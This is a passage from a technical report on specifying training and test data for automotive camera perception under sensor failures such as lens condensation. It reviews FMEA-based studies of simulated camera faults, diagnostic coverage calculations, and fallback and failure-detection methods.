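Adding more conditions would quickly make the grid unmanageable. In the usage group, Shahbeigi and Proma's team have six factors with 144 possible combinations, which they reduce to 108 by removing contradictory ones. Their five groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, or 252 in total if the groups are kept separate. Crossing the groups with one another would produce more than 80 million. The researchers leave the choice of the most critical combinations to future work. A team can keep the grid small by including only conditions that change how the failure affects the image or how hard the task is.

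Existing templates may have no place for the state of the sensor, such as haze on the camera's lens. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, requirements for large driving datasets mainly have parameters for annotation, such as the minimum number of traffic signs, and for the environment, such as country, weather and lighting.

### The correct response, the source and the labels

Gauerhof and colleagues require the detector to perform "as required" during defined failures. No detector can do that through an opaque lens, so a team has to decide what the model should do instead. The example allows three responses. Normal output means the detector meets two of Gauerhof's targets: it misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five and places the person within 50 centimetres of the true position. Wider uncertainty means the detector still reports the pedestrian but gives a larger area, which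 must contain the true position in at least 95 percent of cases. Refusal means the detector reports that it cannot judge that distance band, and the car slows until it can stop within the visible distance.

| Level | Contrast remaining | 10 to under 25 m | 25 to under 50 m | 50 to 75 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% to under 95% | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | 50% to under 75% | Normal | Normal | Wider uncertainty |
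| 3 | 25% to under 50% | Normal | Wider uncertainty | Refusal |
| 4 | Under 25% | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

For simplicity, the table applies to all three light levels. Level 3 has a different response in every distance band, so a developer would not know how to train the model from a single label such as "heavy haze". The safety and product teams also have to agree on these entries, because the car may hit somebody if it refuses too late but will drive very slowly on damp mornings if it refuses too readily.

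The response determines the labels. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) argues that data requirements usually address a dataset's size, balance and completeness but often overlook the properties of its annotations. For the condensation images, the team takes the boxes from a dry camera beside the wet one and corrects for the slightly different viewpoint. It takes the severity level from the striped chart, because two annotators may disagree about what counts as heavy condensation.

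The images can come from production cameras in a climate chamber, from cars on the road or from software that adds haze to clean images. In the example, training can use all three sources but testing can use only real condensation, since a test on software-made haze measures how well the model handles that software's haze. The number of images per cell depends on the miss rate that the test must be able to rule out, so the requirement below uses N as a placeholder.

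### The acceptance test and the trace back to the row

The requirement needs separate tests for the dataset and the model, because a combined test would not show whether the data team or the model developers have work to do.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose checking test images using the software-testing idea that a good test reveals defects. A model's score should therefore fall at first when testers add good new data, as it did in two case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks. If a model performs as well on level 3 haze as on clean images, the team should check whether the haze is as dense as the labels indicate. A lower score is not enough to show that a test is good, however, because unreadable images lower any detector's score. Sahu and Carlan also filter suggested combinations of conditions, such as sunshine with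 snow and a rainbow, by how likely they are in real life.

The target values for the metrics come from the system's safety requirements. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives such values for a car that keeps itself in its lane on a motorway. The car must stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this requirement, the paper derives a limit for the perception system, whose error in estimating the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. The model that detects lane markings must then have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 (the share of real markings that it finds) and a precision above 0.995 (the share of its reported markings that are real).

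Each link between two levels carries a tag that leads to the paragraph justifying it, so a reviewer can find the weak points. For errors that persist over time, the lane-keeping study calculated a required accuracy of 0.973 but settled on 0.889, citing other safeguards in the system and offline validation results. A reader who finds that reduction too generous can easily locate where it was made.

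The limit on consecutive frames matters particularly for condensation, because a wet lens stays wet from one frame to the next. Suppose a lane detector is wrong in 144 consecutive frames of a 1,300-frame recording and right in the rest. Its accuracy is 1,156/1,300, or 0.889, which meets the accuracy requirement. If those wrong detections push the position error above 0.66 metres, the car still exceeds the limit of 143 frames. Such a run can't be detected from an average over shuffled images, so the condensation data must include continuous sequences.

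Shahbeigi, Hawkins and their colleagues leave the derivation of dataset requirements to future work, so the final link from the model to the data is this report's own synthesis. They do ask teams to document operating conditions judged irrelevant to the model. It makes sense to document discarded FMEA rows too, because a row about dropped frames may become relevant when developers replace the model.

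### The finished requirement and a weak one

With all seven steps complete, the requirement for the front camera reads as follows.

| Field | Requirement DR-07: condensation on the front camera's lens |
|---|---|
| FMEA rows | C-12 (worn seal), C-13 (failed lens heater), C-15 (saturated drying agent); highest severity 9 |
| Output effect | Haze that covers the whole image and stays fixed to the lens |
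| Severity | Four levels by contrast remaining: 75% to under 95%, 50% to under 75%, 25% to under 50%, under 25% |
| Operating conditions | Daylight (over 1,000 lux), dusk (10 to 1,000 lux), night (under 10 lux); pedestrian at 10 to under 25, 25 to under 50 or 50 to 75 metres |
| Cells | 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 |
| Correct response | Normal output, wider uncertainty or refusal, as the response table specifies |
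| Source | Training set: real or simulated haze, with a mark to distinguish them. Test set: real condensation on production cameras |
| Labels | Boxes and distances from a dry second camera; level from the striped chart before and after each recording; response from the response table |
| Quantity | At least N_train training sequences and N_test test sequences per cell, from different cameras and different days; the same numbers without pedestrians for each combination of haze and light |
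| Data cleaning | Cleaning scripts must keep these sequences |
| Dataset test | A script counts the sequences in each cell. A second person remeasures the haze in a random 5% of them. The dataset fails if any cell is short or if more than 2% of the sample has the wrong level |
| Model test | The model must give the correct response in each cell separately. For normal output, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one of any five consecutive frames |
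| Trace | Hazard H-3 (car fails to stop for a pedestrian), FMEA rows, this requirement, dataset version, test report |
| Review | Whenever the camera, seal, heater, model or any listed FMEA row changes |

The team has to replace N_train and N_test with numbers before it approves the requirement. The sequences without pedestrians keep the model from associating haze with people.

A weak version of the requirement would be "include degraded images". One grainy night photograph would satisfy it, as would 10,000 copies of a clean image with the same slight blur, but neither would help with a wet lens. Two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same dataset, and neither could show that the other was wrong. The weak version also doesn't define the correct response to an opaque image, so developers could train the model to guess at pedestrians. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric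 Systems* (2026) describes the elements of a data requirement, such as sources, volume and quality thresholds, as testable obligations, and "include degraded images" specifies none of them.

A vague requirement can still be useful. The one Gauerhof and colleagues wrote was enough to reject JAAD, which had no examples of failures. It would help much less in deciding whether a dataset with some examples had enough of the right ones.

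### Why the ratings do not set a share of the dataset

Dividing the dataset in proportion to the risk priority numbers would not work, because none of the ratings behind them measures the need for examples. The ratings are also only ordinal, so condensation's score of 216 doesn't justify giving it twice as many images as a failure that scores 108.

A dataset that followed the occurrence ratings would contain almost no condensation, the very shortage the requirement is meant to correct. The detection rating is also a poor guide. If the hardware team introduced a better leak test and lowered the detection rating from 6 to 3, the risk priority number would fall to 108 and the plan would include half as many condensation images, although a wet lens would look the same and be just as hard for the model.

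Severity depends on the situation as well as the failure. Shahbeigi and Hawkins's team point out that missing a pedestrian on the pavement may pose negligible risk to the car, whereas missing one in its path could be catastrophic. The FMEA row lists a single severity of 9 for both cases. Severity also doesn't measure how much a failure's appearance varies. A stuck exposure control that turns every image black might have a severity of 10, but a model needs few examples to recognise black images. Droplets differ in size, density and position, and they interact with every light source in the scene.

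The ratings are still useful for other decisions. A high severity rating is a good reason to write a requirement early and to set a strict model test. The failure rate behind the occurrence rating helps the team estimate how many cars will encounter the haze in a year. Developers should base the number of training images on the model's measured errors. If the model fails at level 2 at night, they can add examples of that condition until it passes, while checking that it doesn't get worse on clean images.

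### Finding and filling the gaps

A team at Bosch and the University of Kassel has described a similar cycle. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, presented at a 2025 conference, start with a trained model, its dataset and a set of safety requirements. They divide the operating domain into dimensions such as time of day, weather and distance to a pedestrian, and generate synthetic test images for the combinations of interest. In a given combination o, the model is acceptable if

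P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α,

where s is its performance score, τ is the minimum score and 1 − α is the required confidence. With τ = 0.8 and α = 0.05, the team must be at least 95 percent confident that the true score in that combination is 0.8 or more.

A combination can fail this test for two reasons. If a cell has only five images and the model gets four right, the model's true score could easily be above or below 0.8. This is a data gap, and more test images would resolve it. If the cell has 500 images and the model gets 300 right, the team has a confirmed performance gap and needs better training data or a better model.

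Moustafa and colleagues also separate uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty inherent in the data. This distinction can help a team revise its response table. If the model keeps failing at level 3 at 40 metres no matter how many examples it trains on, the pixels may no longer contain enough information, and the table should list refusal as the correct response.

The developers look for three kinds of gap in the data. For condensation, a whole subgroup could be absent (no haze at night), the classes within a subgroup could be unbalanced (haze at night, but never with a pedestrian), or the images could lack variety (every image has the same droplet pattern). The developers then generate synthetic images to fill the gap, add them to the real training data, retrain and test again. They may also revise the requirements at this stage.

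To limit the number of tests, Moustafa and colleagues suggest n-wise testing, which covers every combination of values for any n dimensions rather than for all dimensions at once. With n = 2, 12 well-chosen cells of the condensation grid cover every pair of haze and light, haze and distance, and light and distance. Moustafa and colleagues would increase n for safety-critical combinations, and a severity of 9 is a good reason to test all 36 cells.

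One part of their argument for rare subgroups is doubtful. They calculate the model's total risk by multiplying its risk in each subgroup by that subgroup's probability and adding the results. They conclude that even small errors in rare subgroups can significantly raise the total. But a low probability shrinks a subgroup's contribution to this sum, unless its errors have very severe consequences. This is a reason to test each cell separately, as their acceptance formula does, rather than rely on the total.

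The paper reports no experiments, so it is still unknown whether the cycle improves a detector. It also follows ISO 21448 and starts from the operating domain, not from an FMEA. Adding lens haze as another dimension would be straightforward in principle, but generating haze that resembles real haze would be harder.

### What practitioners find hard to specify

Interviews with people who build these systems suggest that the hardest steps would be specifying annotation precision and passing requirements between teams. For *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies in 2021 and 2022, 17 of whom discussed how to break high-level requirements down into smaller ones. Interviewees could often estimate how accurate a system had to be for a given function, but they found it much harder to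 say how precise the annotations had to be, because that depends on how the software uses them. One warned that details easily get lost when a requirement passes through several teams.

Another interviewee, who worked on image quality, could set objective requirements for properties such as sharpness but found that these did not translate linearly into model performance. This is a problem for any severity scale that divides contrast into equal bands. A detector might work well until 45 percent of the contrast remains and then fail abruptly at 40, in the middle of level 3. The team should treat the first boundaries as provisional and move them after testing, which also means relabelling the images from the recorded measurements.

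Precise requirements can also be impossible to meet. One interviewee described clients who specified the accuracy of annotations very clearly and then sent data from which nobody could achieve it. Another said that annotators may be less accurate on images of a rainy night than on daytime ones. A wet lens would make both problems worse, which is a reason to get the boxes from a dry camera.

Malleswaran and Dinakaran (2022) conducted ten interviews about training data and monitoring for *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, a master's thesis with the automotive supplier Veoneer. They found no clear metrics for the right variety of data, few guidelines for selecting it and uncertainty about the domain in which the system had to work. More data also costs more, because companies pay for the car, the equipment and the driver. One interviewee said that the recordings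 were too large to send over an ordinary internet connection, and called the search for the right amount and variety of data "a two-sided optimization".

These findings are not fully independent, because two of the researchers behind Habibullah's study also supervised the thesis. Both studies relied largely on Swedish industry contacts and predate ISO/PAS 8800, and neither is specifically about sensor failures. But the difficulties they describe concern data requirements in general, and are probably no easier to handle when a sensor is failing.

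Some of Habibullah's interviewees doubted that engineers could write all the requirements for an autonomous vehicle in advance. One expected to start with a rough, obvious set and learn the rest through real-world testing. In the condensation example, engineers could first record a few sequences in each of the 36 cells, then decide which boundaries to move and where to spend the rest of the budget.

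## What happened when camera failures from an FMEA were added to training images

Researchers at the University of Florence used an FMEA to create training images directly, without writing data requirements like the one for condensation. In work published in 2022 and 2023, they listed the ways a camera can fail, imitated the effects on its output in software, and trained image classifiers on the altered pictures. They measured whether including these failures in the training set helped the networks handle them.

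### A camera in five components

*RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2022) presents an FMEA of a car's front camera, which it divides into five components. The lens gathers light, and the camera body holds and protects the electronics. The image sensor is a grid of millions of receivers that measure the amount of light but not its colour. A Bayer filter, a mosaic of tiny colour filters on top of the sensor, therefore lets only red, green or blue light through to each receiver. The image signal processor turns the resulting raw file into a picture. It estimates each pixel's two missing colours from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing), reduces noise, sharpens edges and corrects lens distortion.

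For each failure, Ceccarelli and Secci recorded the component, its input and output, and whether the camera then delivers an altered image or no image. Condensation has two entries because moisture on the lens produces halos in the image, while moisture inside the body can stop the camera working.

The list has 26 named failures, which Ceccarelli and Secci checked against the literature. Not all of them are faults in the strict sense. For instance, a camera in perfect condition can produce flare, the coloured spots that appear when sunlight reflects inside the lens.

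Ceccarelli and Secci had no reference data for credible risk ratings, so they left the failures unrated and ran experiments instead. An experiment can measure how much a failure harms a particular model, but not how often cameras fail in that way, so the occurrence column remained empty.

Only half of the 26 failures reached the later training study.

| Reason for leaving failures out | Failures | Number left |
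|---|---|---|
| (Full list) | | 26 |
| The camera delivers no image | Electrical overload, unresponsive processor, water | 23 |
| The effect on the image can take many forms | Salt water, heat, sand | 20 |
| Ceccarelli and Secci considered them very rare | Bright lines, wind | 18 |
| Another failure has a similar effect | Broken vibration reduction (blur), spots on the sensor (dirt) | 16 |
| The test images did not come from wide-angle lenses | Uncorrected lens distortion | 15 |
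| The training study did not include them | Flare, missing sharpness correction | 13 |

Leaving out missing images and merging similar effects makes sense for a dataset. Omitting failures because they are rare is harder to justify, especially without data on how often they occur. For example, a lidar's laser can damage the image sensor and cause bright lines in the image, which ordinary recordings are unlikely to contain.

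### Six object detectors on altered street images

Ceccarelli and Secci wrote software to imitate the 15 remaining failures at various strengths, 130 configurations in all. They applied each configuration to street images from KITTI and ran six object detectors on the results. Four of the detectors use a single camera: FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and ResNet50. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, compare images from a pair of cameras, and the researchers altered the images from only one of the pair. The test used 480 images for the single-camera detectors and 500 image pairs for the others.

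They scored the detection of cars by average precision (AP). A detector that reports more uncertain objects usually gains recall but loses precision. AP summarises this trade-off by averaging the precision over 40 levels of recall:

AP = (1/40) · Σ p(r),

where p(r) is the highest precision that the detector achieves at a recall of at least r. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the labelled box by at least 70 percent.

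Flare cut AP from 87 to 60 percent for FastBox and from 89 to 57 percent for SqueezeDet+. No detector exceeded 60 percent when the images were blurred, although a person could still recognise the vehicles. Dead pixels did little harm. In the worst case, 500 dead pixels lowered ResNet50's AP from 88 to 84 percent. Most scratches and dirt also made little difference to most detectors.

The loss of the Bayer filter, which the software imitated by turning the picture grey, gave the most surprising result. The AP of most detectors fell below 10 percent, although a person can easily find the cars in a grey photograph. Disp R-CNN failed to run, while DSGN still performed fairly well. Ceccarelli and Secci note that none of the detectors had been trained on images with altered colours. An engineer who estimated severity by looking at the pictures would probably have rated this failure too low and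 500 dead pixels too high.

A second camera helped with some failures but not others. Flare lowered the scores of DSGN and Disp R-CNN by at most 13 points, perhaps because the undamaged image partly compensated for the spots. But large brightness changes in one camera severely reduced their scores, even though the other camera still produced a good image.

Some of the scores reflect the simulation more than the failure. To imitate missing demosaicing, the software split each pixel into its colour components, which made the image larger. DSGN could not process it and four other detectors scored zero, whereas Disp R-CNN still reached 89 percent when it drew boxes in the flat image. Ceccarelli and Secci attribute the processing problems to the image size, so the zeros are poor evidence of how well a detector recognises cars in raw colours. Small differences are also unreliable. When Disp R-CNN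 located cars in three dimensions, its score rose from about 58 to 63 percent after the software added a line of dead pixels, although there is no obvious reason why a damaged sensor should help.

### 2,700 simulated drives

A detector's score on separate images does not show whether a car would crash. Ceccarelli and Secci therefore also altered the images fed to a self-driving agent in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At each step the agent received one small camera image and the car's speed, and predicted five points along the path ahead. A simple controller turned these points into steering, throttle and braking.

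The agent drove 150 routes with clean images and repeated them with each of 17 failure configurations, for a total of 2,700 drives (18 × 150), or about 80 hours of simulated driving. A third of the routes were straight, a third had one turn, and the rest were longer trips with several turns. All were in the same small town, with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, in three kinds of weather. A drive failed if the car hit something or took longer than it would have at an average of 10 kilometres per hour.

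With clean images, the driving agent had 4 collisions, all on the longer trips. It had 5 with a single dead pixel and 6 with banding, a pattern of faint parallel lines. The worst results came from black images, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. Most collisions happened in turns. On straight roads, the agent could often still avoid a vehicle directly ahead, even when the image was too poor for it to plan a turn.

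The share of successful drives can be a misleading measure of safety. Some drives on straight roads succeeded with completely black images because the car kept going blindly and nothing was in its way. In other cases, the car stopped for another vehicle and never started again, so it failed the test by running out of time without hurting anyone.

This agent had already trained on images with blur, noise, missing pixels and altered colours. Blur and noise were still among the five worst failures, perhaps because the simulated failures were stronger than the alterations in training.

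### A severity score from a small robot

In *Performance Index Modeling from Fault Injection Analysis for an Autonomous Lane-Keeping System*, Khound, Mohammed and colleagues (2023) tried to summarize tests of this kind with one number per failure. They used a one-tenth-scale car that followed a marked lane in a laboratory. A neural network converted each camera image into a steering command between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). The researchers added five failures to the images, each at slight, medium and extreme levels.

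They began with images recorded on a normal drive. For each failure, they fed the network both the original and the altered images and calculated the typical difference between its steering commands,

Θ = √[(1/N) · Σ (θ_f(i) − θ(i))²],

where θ(i) is the command for the original image i, θ_f(i) the command for the altered one and N the number of images. They then let the robot drive with the failure active and measured how far its path departed from the normal one. They divided each set of results by its highest value, so that the worst of the 15 combinations scored 1.

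| Failure | Steering on recorded images (slight / medium / extreme) | Path while driving (slight / medium / extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.22 / 0.36 / 0.64 | 0.32 / 0.54 / 0.49 |
| Rain on the lens | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.54 / 0.53 |
| Cracked lens | 0.30 / 0.19 / 0.37 | 0.31 / 0.42 / 0.44 |
| Speckle noise | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.35 / 1.00 / 0.62 |
| Uncorrected colour fringes | 0.99 / 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.17 / 0.52 / 0.46 |

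The two measures differ most for slight colour fringes, which appear when the processor fails to correct the lens's uneven bending of different colours. This failure has the second-highest score on recorded images and the lowest in driving. The final index is a weighted average of the two scores, again divided by the highest value. Khound and colleagues gave the recorded images a weight of 0.75, which gives slight fringes an index of 0.89. They would prefer to give the driving result more weight if they could measure the path accurately. With the weights reversed, the index would be 0.39.

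The driving scores are also less reliable. The robot estimated its path from motion sensors whose errors build up quickly, so each test lasted only about six seconds. Each score comes from a single test. For four of the five failures, the extreme level scored lower than the medium one. This may be chance, or the levels may not be in the right order, since the researchers chose the overlay pictures for rain and cracks by intuition. Neither measure records whether the robot left its lane, which would matter most for a severity rating.

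Khound and colleagues present these numbers as a demonstration of the method. With repeated tests and better position measurements, a similar procedure could help a team justify the severity ratings in its FMEA. The team would have to repeat the procedure after retraining the model, because the same failure may then do less harm.

### Traffic signs before any training on failures

In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* (2022), Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues in the Florence group next tested traffic sign networks that had trained only on ordinary images. They used three public datasets of German, Belgian and Italian signs and three networks that were already several years old (AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2). The networks sorted pictures of single signs into eight or nine broad categories, such as blue rectangular signs.

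The researchers simulated 13 camera failures in 103 configurations and applied every configuration to every image. They made images darker or brighter, blurred them, turned pixels black or added speckle noise. For dirt, ice, rain, condensation and broken lenses, they laid ready-made pictures of these effects over the signs.

On clean images, the best network for each dataset correctly classified 99.35 percent of the German signs, 99.72 percent of the Belgian and 96.03 percent of the Italian. Most failures lowered accuracy noticeably, and noise, ice, extreme brightness and broken lenses lowered it most. Missing colour correction had almost no effect on the sign classifiers, although it had seriously harmed the object detectors and the lane-keeping network. The severity of a camera failure evidently depends on the task and the model as well as on the camera.

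Atif and colleagues first tried a remedy that needs no failed images in training. A car's camera captures a sign in several frames as the car passes, so they classified three images of the same sign and had another classifier combine the results. This raised accuracy on clean images to 100 percent for all three datasets. On the German signs, it also eliminated all errors for six of the failures, including dirt, blur and condensation. It did little against noise, ice, extreme brightness or broken lenses. When the same strong noise spoils all three images, the extra images add little information.

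### Training on the altered images

The following year, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, added the altered images to the training data. They kept the three datasets, the three networks and the 103 configurations. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained a regular version on clean images and an augmented version on both clean and altered images. All 18 versions started from networks already trained to classify everyday photographs.

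The augmented networks did far better on failed images. Their accuracy was nearly perfect for banding, black pixels, missing demosaicing and rain, and close to 1 for most other failures. Some ice images remained difficult, and on the Italian signs the best augmented network's accuracy fell to 0.894 in one ice configuration because the ice covered important parts of the sign. On the Belgian signs, its accuracy for ice was never below 0.976.

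Strong noise and very bright images caused more errors than ice. At the highest brightness setting, the image is almost entirely white. The earlier study noted that people may not be able to recognise a sign in such a picture, so it is debatable whether a network should classify it. The experiment counted only correct and incorrect classifications and did not let a network leave an image unclassified. On the German signs, however, the networks trained on augmented images coped with even the brightest images, which suggests that some of these images still contained usable information.

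Accuracy also improved on clean images, even though adding unusual examples can make a model worse at its ordinary task. Errors fell from 82 to 0 among 12,570 German signs, from 46 to 9 among 1,159 Italian signs, and from 7 to 3 among 2,505 Belgian signs, though the Belgian difference is too small to mean much.

### Adding one failure at a time

To find out which failures caused the gains, Atif and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on the Italian dataset 13 more times, each time adding images with only one kind of failure to the clean ones. The table below gives the accuracy in the worst configuration of each failure tested.

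| Failure in the test images | Trained on clean images | Clean images plus this failure | Clean images plus all 13 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Condensation | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Broken lens | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Ice | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Noise | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Brightness | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

For 12 of the 13 failures, the most helpful addition was images with that same failure. For dirt, these images account for nearly the whole improvement, and the other 12 failures add only about one percentage point. None of the other failures, added on its own, improved the worst result for noise. These results support writing a separate data requirement for each output effect. Training on every failure can also reduce performance, as the network trained on all 13 did slightly worse on noise than the one trained on noise alone.

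Condensation is the exception, because training on images of broken lenses helped slightly more than training on images of condensation. This may be because the two effects have something in common, or because the researchers had 15 pictures of broken lenses to lay over the signs but only 3 of condensation, so the broken-lens training set was larger and more varied.

Dirt had 36 overlay pictures and ice had 4, so dirt made up more than a third of the 103 configurations. These shares were not based on risk ratings or measured need. To find out how much training data each failure needs, a team would have to vary the number of images for one failure at a time while keeping everything else the same.

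### What else could explain the gains

The test images showed different signs from the training images but contained the same simulated failures, with the same 36 dirt pictures laid over both sets. A network could therefore learn to ignore these patterns without learning to cope with dirt in general. The researchers could have checked this by training with, say, 27 of the dirt pictures and testing with the other 9. The experiment shows that a network can learn to recognize new signs under alterations it was trained on, but not how it would handle a different pattern of dirt, let alone dirt on a real camera.

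The two groups of networks also differed in how long they trained. Both went through their training images 10 times, in batches of 32, with one parameter update per batch. The augmented set contained 103 altered copies of every clean image, so it was 104 times as large. With 3,200 clean images, for example, training would update a regular network 1,000 times and an augmented network 104,000 times, if the team used the whole augmented set.

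Longer training might explain much of the improvement on clean images. Among the 13 networks trained on a single failure, those trained on broken lenses (0.032), dirt (0.030) and blur (0.027) gained the most accuracy on clean images. These three failures also had the most configurations, and so the most training images. The number of images cannot be the only factor, because noise had nine configurations and improved accuracy on clean images by only 0.002. A fairer comparison would give the regular networks as many weight updates as the augmented ones.

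Longer training is less likely to explain the gains on images with camera failures, since clean images of signs contain little information about what ice or speckle noise looks like. The network also usually improved most on the failure it had trained on, which suggests that the gains came from the content of the added images.

Another difference between the groups makes it harder to compare this method with ordinary augmentation. The regular networks trained on randomly resized and shifted images, a common way to add variety, while the augmented networks did not. Atif and colleagues conclude that altering images to imitate camera failures works better than these common techniques. They did not train a network with both, though a developer would probably want to combine them.

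Their explanation for the better results is also uncertain. They used LIME, a tool that estimates which areas of an image contribute most to a classification, on four Italian signs that only the augmented network had classified correctly. The regular network relied on many weak features spread over the image, while the augmented one relied on a few strong features, which the researchers consider an advantage. But in the 2022 study, Atif and colleagues suggested that AlexNet was more robust than InceptionV3 because its features were scattered, so a scratch was less likely to cover them all. Both explanations may be right for the networks they describe, but four images are too few to establish a general rule.

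The task was also easier than the one a car faces, because the datasets supply pictures of individual signs and the networks did not have to find a sign in a street scene. In a real car, dirt on the lens might hide a distant sign completely, and the classifier would never receive it. The software also applied each failure to the picture of the sign, not the full camera frame. Colour fringes are strongest towards the edge of a frame, so they appeared around the edge of the sign regardless of where it had been in the original scene.

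The 13 failures cover all the main components of the camera but leave out half of the FMEA's entries, including those considered very rare, although Atif and colleagues describe the set as complete, based on the FMEA. The average results also give all errors equal weight. Without credible severity and occurrence ratings, the researchers could not say whether the remaining errors on icy or noisy images would be acceptable in a car. They planned to add a failure detector that would discard images too badly damaged for the augmented network to classify.

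## The view that failed sensor data should be detected and kept from the model

Functional safety engineers normally deal with a failed part by diagnosing the fault and moving the system to a safe state. *Improving Functional Safety of Automotive Video Data Transmission and Processing Systems* (2021), from a joint project of a car maker with industrial and academic partners, says ISO 26262 expects built-in checks to detect, indicate and control faults, prevent them from staying hidden, bring the system to a safe state or keep it there, and carry out a planned strategy for warning the driver and reducing the system's functions. A model that merely copes with bad data does none of this. On this view, adding images of clouded lenses to the training set solves the wrong problem, because the car should not be relying on a clouded camera.

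### Hidden faults and confident guesses

Suppose a car has two front cameras and a model that has learned to drive when one of them clouds over. The seal of the first camera wears out, the model relies on the second, and the driver notices nothing. If each camera fails once in a million hours and a warning gets the first one repaired within 10 hours of driving, the chance that the second fails before the repair is about 1 in 100,000. If nobody knows about the fault and the car drives another 2,000 hours, the chance is about 1 in 500. A double failure is then 200 times as likely, because the model drove well enough with one camera that nobody noticed the first fault.

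The other danger is an opaque image, which contains no information about the scene. A typical classifier outputs probabilities that add up to 1, with no option for "cannot tell" unless the developers add one. If 70 percent of the opaque training images come from an empty road, the best the model can do with an opaque image is to report an empty road with 70 percent confidence. More training on opaque images may make that confidence more accurate, but it cannot help the model detect a pedestrian the image doesn't show.

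### Failure rates and diagnostic coverage

To find out how much the checks catch, engineers extend the FMEA into a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). It replaces the ratings from 1 to 10 with failure rates, usually in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. For each failure mode, the engineers estimate the rate of dangerous failures λ and the share c that a check detects. The diagnostic coverage of the whole component is then

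DC = Σ cᵢ·λᵢ / Σ λᵢ.

The fleet considered earlier had one dangerous camera failure per million hours (1,000 FIT) and 90 percent coverage. The invented FMEDA below would produce those figures.

| Failure | Dangerous rate (FIT) | Share detected | Detected (FIT) | Undetected (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 500 | 99% | 495 | 5 |
| Pixels corrupted in transmission | 300 | 99% | 297 | 3 |
| Frozen image | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
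| Haze from a worn seal | 100 | 18% | 18 | 82 |
| Total | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |

Haze makes up 10 percent of the dangerous failures but 82 percent of the undetected ones. The overall detection rate of 90 percent does not show this, because the checks work best on failures that are easy to recognise, such as a missing image. The last column is the list that the data team needs from the hardware team.

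A real FMEDA might omit the haze, because the hardware metrics in ISO 26262 concern electrical and electronic parts, and a seal is neither. Leaving it out would raise the coverage to 882/900, or 98 percent, without making the camera any safer.

The checks also have to work quickly enough. ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the time between a fault and the hazard it could cause if no safety mechanism intervened. A check that detects a frozen image after five seconds is of little use if the car could hit somebody after two seconds.

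### What the car can do after an alarm

If another sensor covers the same area, the car can switch to it. This works best when the two sensors fail for different reasons. Two cameras behind the same damp windscreen may mist up together. A radar would keep working, but it could not read a traffic sign.

The car can also slow down until it can stop within the distance it can still see reliably. If d is that distance, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration, the highest safe speed v for a stationary obstacle satisfies

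v·t + v²/(2a) = d.

With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a car whose sensors can detect obstacles 50 metres away may drive at up to 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. If haze reduces the distance to 25 metres, the limit falls to about 49 kilometres per hour. Slowing down therefore keeps the function available, at least where slower traffic is not itself a hazard.

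A controlled stop is the last resort, because a car standing in a motorway lane is also in danger. Ideally, the car should reach the hard shoulder first, which requires some working sensors. In a driver-assistance system, the fallback is usually the driver, who needs time to look up, understand the situation and act, while a car at 72 kilometres per hour travels 20 metres every second.

### How failure detectors work

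The simplest detectors check the signal itself. The automotive video study describes a mechanism that calculates checksums, short numbers derived from the pixels, for up to four rectangular areas of the image. If the checksums at two points in the system differ, something has corrupted the image between them. The mechanism detects this corruption with a diagnostic coverage of at least 99 percent. If a camera's checksum stays the same from one frame to the next, the image has frozen. Coverage of frozen images varies more because it depends on the video and the chosen areas. The check also reacts to harmless changes, so it may be useless in a system that compresses images or adjusts their colours.

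Checksums cannot reveal condensation on a lens. The project aimed at "light-to-light" protection, which begins where the camera converts light into an electrical signal. Condensation makes the image hazy before that point, so the system transmits the hazy image correctly and every checksum matches. A detector has to look for haze in the image itself, for example by measuring sharpness or contrast, but a plain wall or a foggy road also has little contrast.

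Another method compares sensors that should agree. Suppose two pressure sensors in a brake line each have random noise with a standard deviation of 1 bar. The difference between their readings then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 bar. If the alarm threshold is three times that, 4.24 bar, healthy sensors exceed it in only 0.27 percent of comparisons. An offset of 10 bar in one sensor sets off the alarm almost every time, but an offset of 2 bar does so only about 6 percent of the time. Comparing two sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong. To find out, the system can add a third sensor and use the two that agree, or check the readings against another measurement, such as the position of the brake pedal.

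A third method needs no examples of failures. Developers train a model only on healthy data and measure how far each new input departs from that data. A common version is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then reconstructs it. A network trained only on clear images tends to reconstruct a hazy one badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. This method can detect failures that nobody listed in the FMEA. But it responds to anything unusual, so the first snow of the winter may trigger it and a pressure sensor stuck at a normal value may not.

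### DeepFMEA and the monitoring of machines

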